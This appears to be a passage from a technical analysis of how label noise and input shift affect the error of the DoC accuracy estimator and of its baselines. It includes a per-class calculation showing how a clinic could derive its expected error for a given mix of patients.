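The label noise lowers every DoC estimate by six points. This makes the estimates worse on average without an input shift and better with one, where most of them were too high. The two changes cancel in the overall MAE, which is 10.0 points with or without the noise, so reporting only the overall MAE would hide the effect. Reporting only the mean signed error would also mislead readers, because by that measure the noise appears to remove DoC's bias. Without an input shift, the noise also changes the best estimator from DoC to average confidence.

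With correct labels and an input shift, DoC's MAE is only 1.5 points lower than that of the baseline, which uses the source accuracy as its estimate. Both overestimate accuracy by about 30 points in the worst case.

The per-class errors explain the pattern. With correct validation labels, DoC's nine-point underestimate on the first class stays the same under the input shift, but its overestimate on the second class grows from nine points to 33. A clinic where 30% of patients belong to the second class can use these figures to calculate its expected error under the input shift, $0.7\times(-9)+0.3\times33=+3.6$ points, even though the test did not include that mix.

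Finally, suppose the scoring labels had the same 10% noise as the validation labels. Without an input shift, the scored accuracies would be 83.6%, 74% and 64.4%, and DoC's apparent MAE would be 3.2 points. This is less than half its real MAE of 6.8 and also lower than its MAE of 4.8 with correct labels throughout. The test would therefore seem to show that wrong labels make DoC more accurate.
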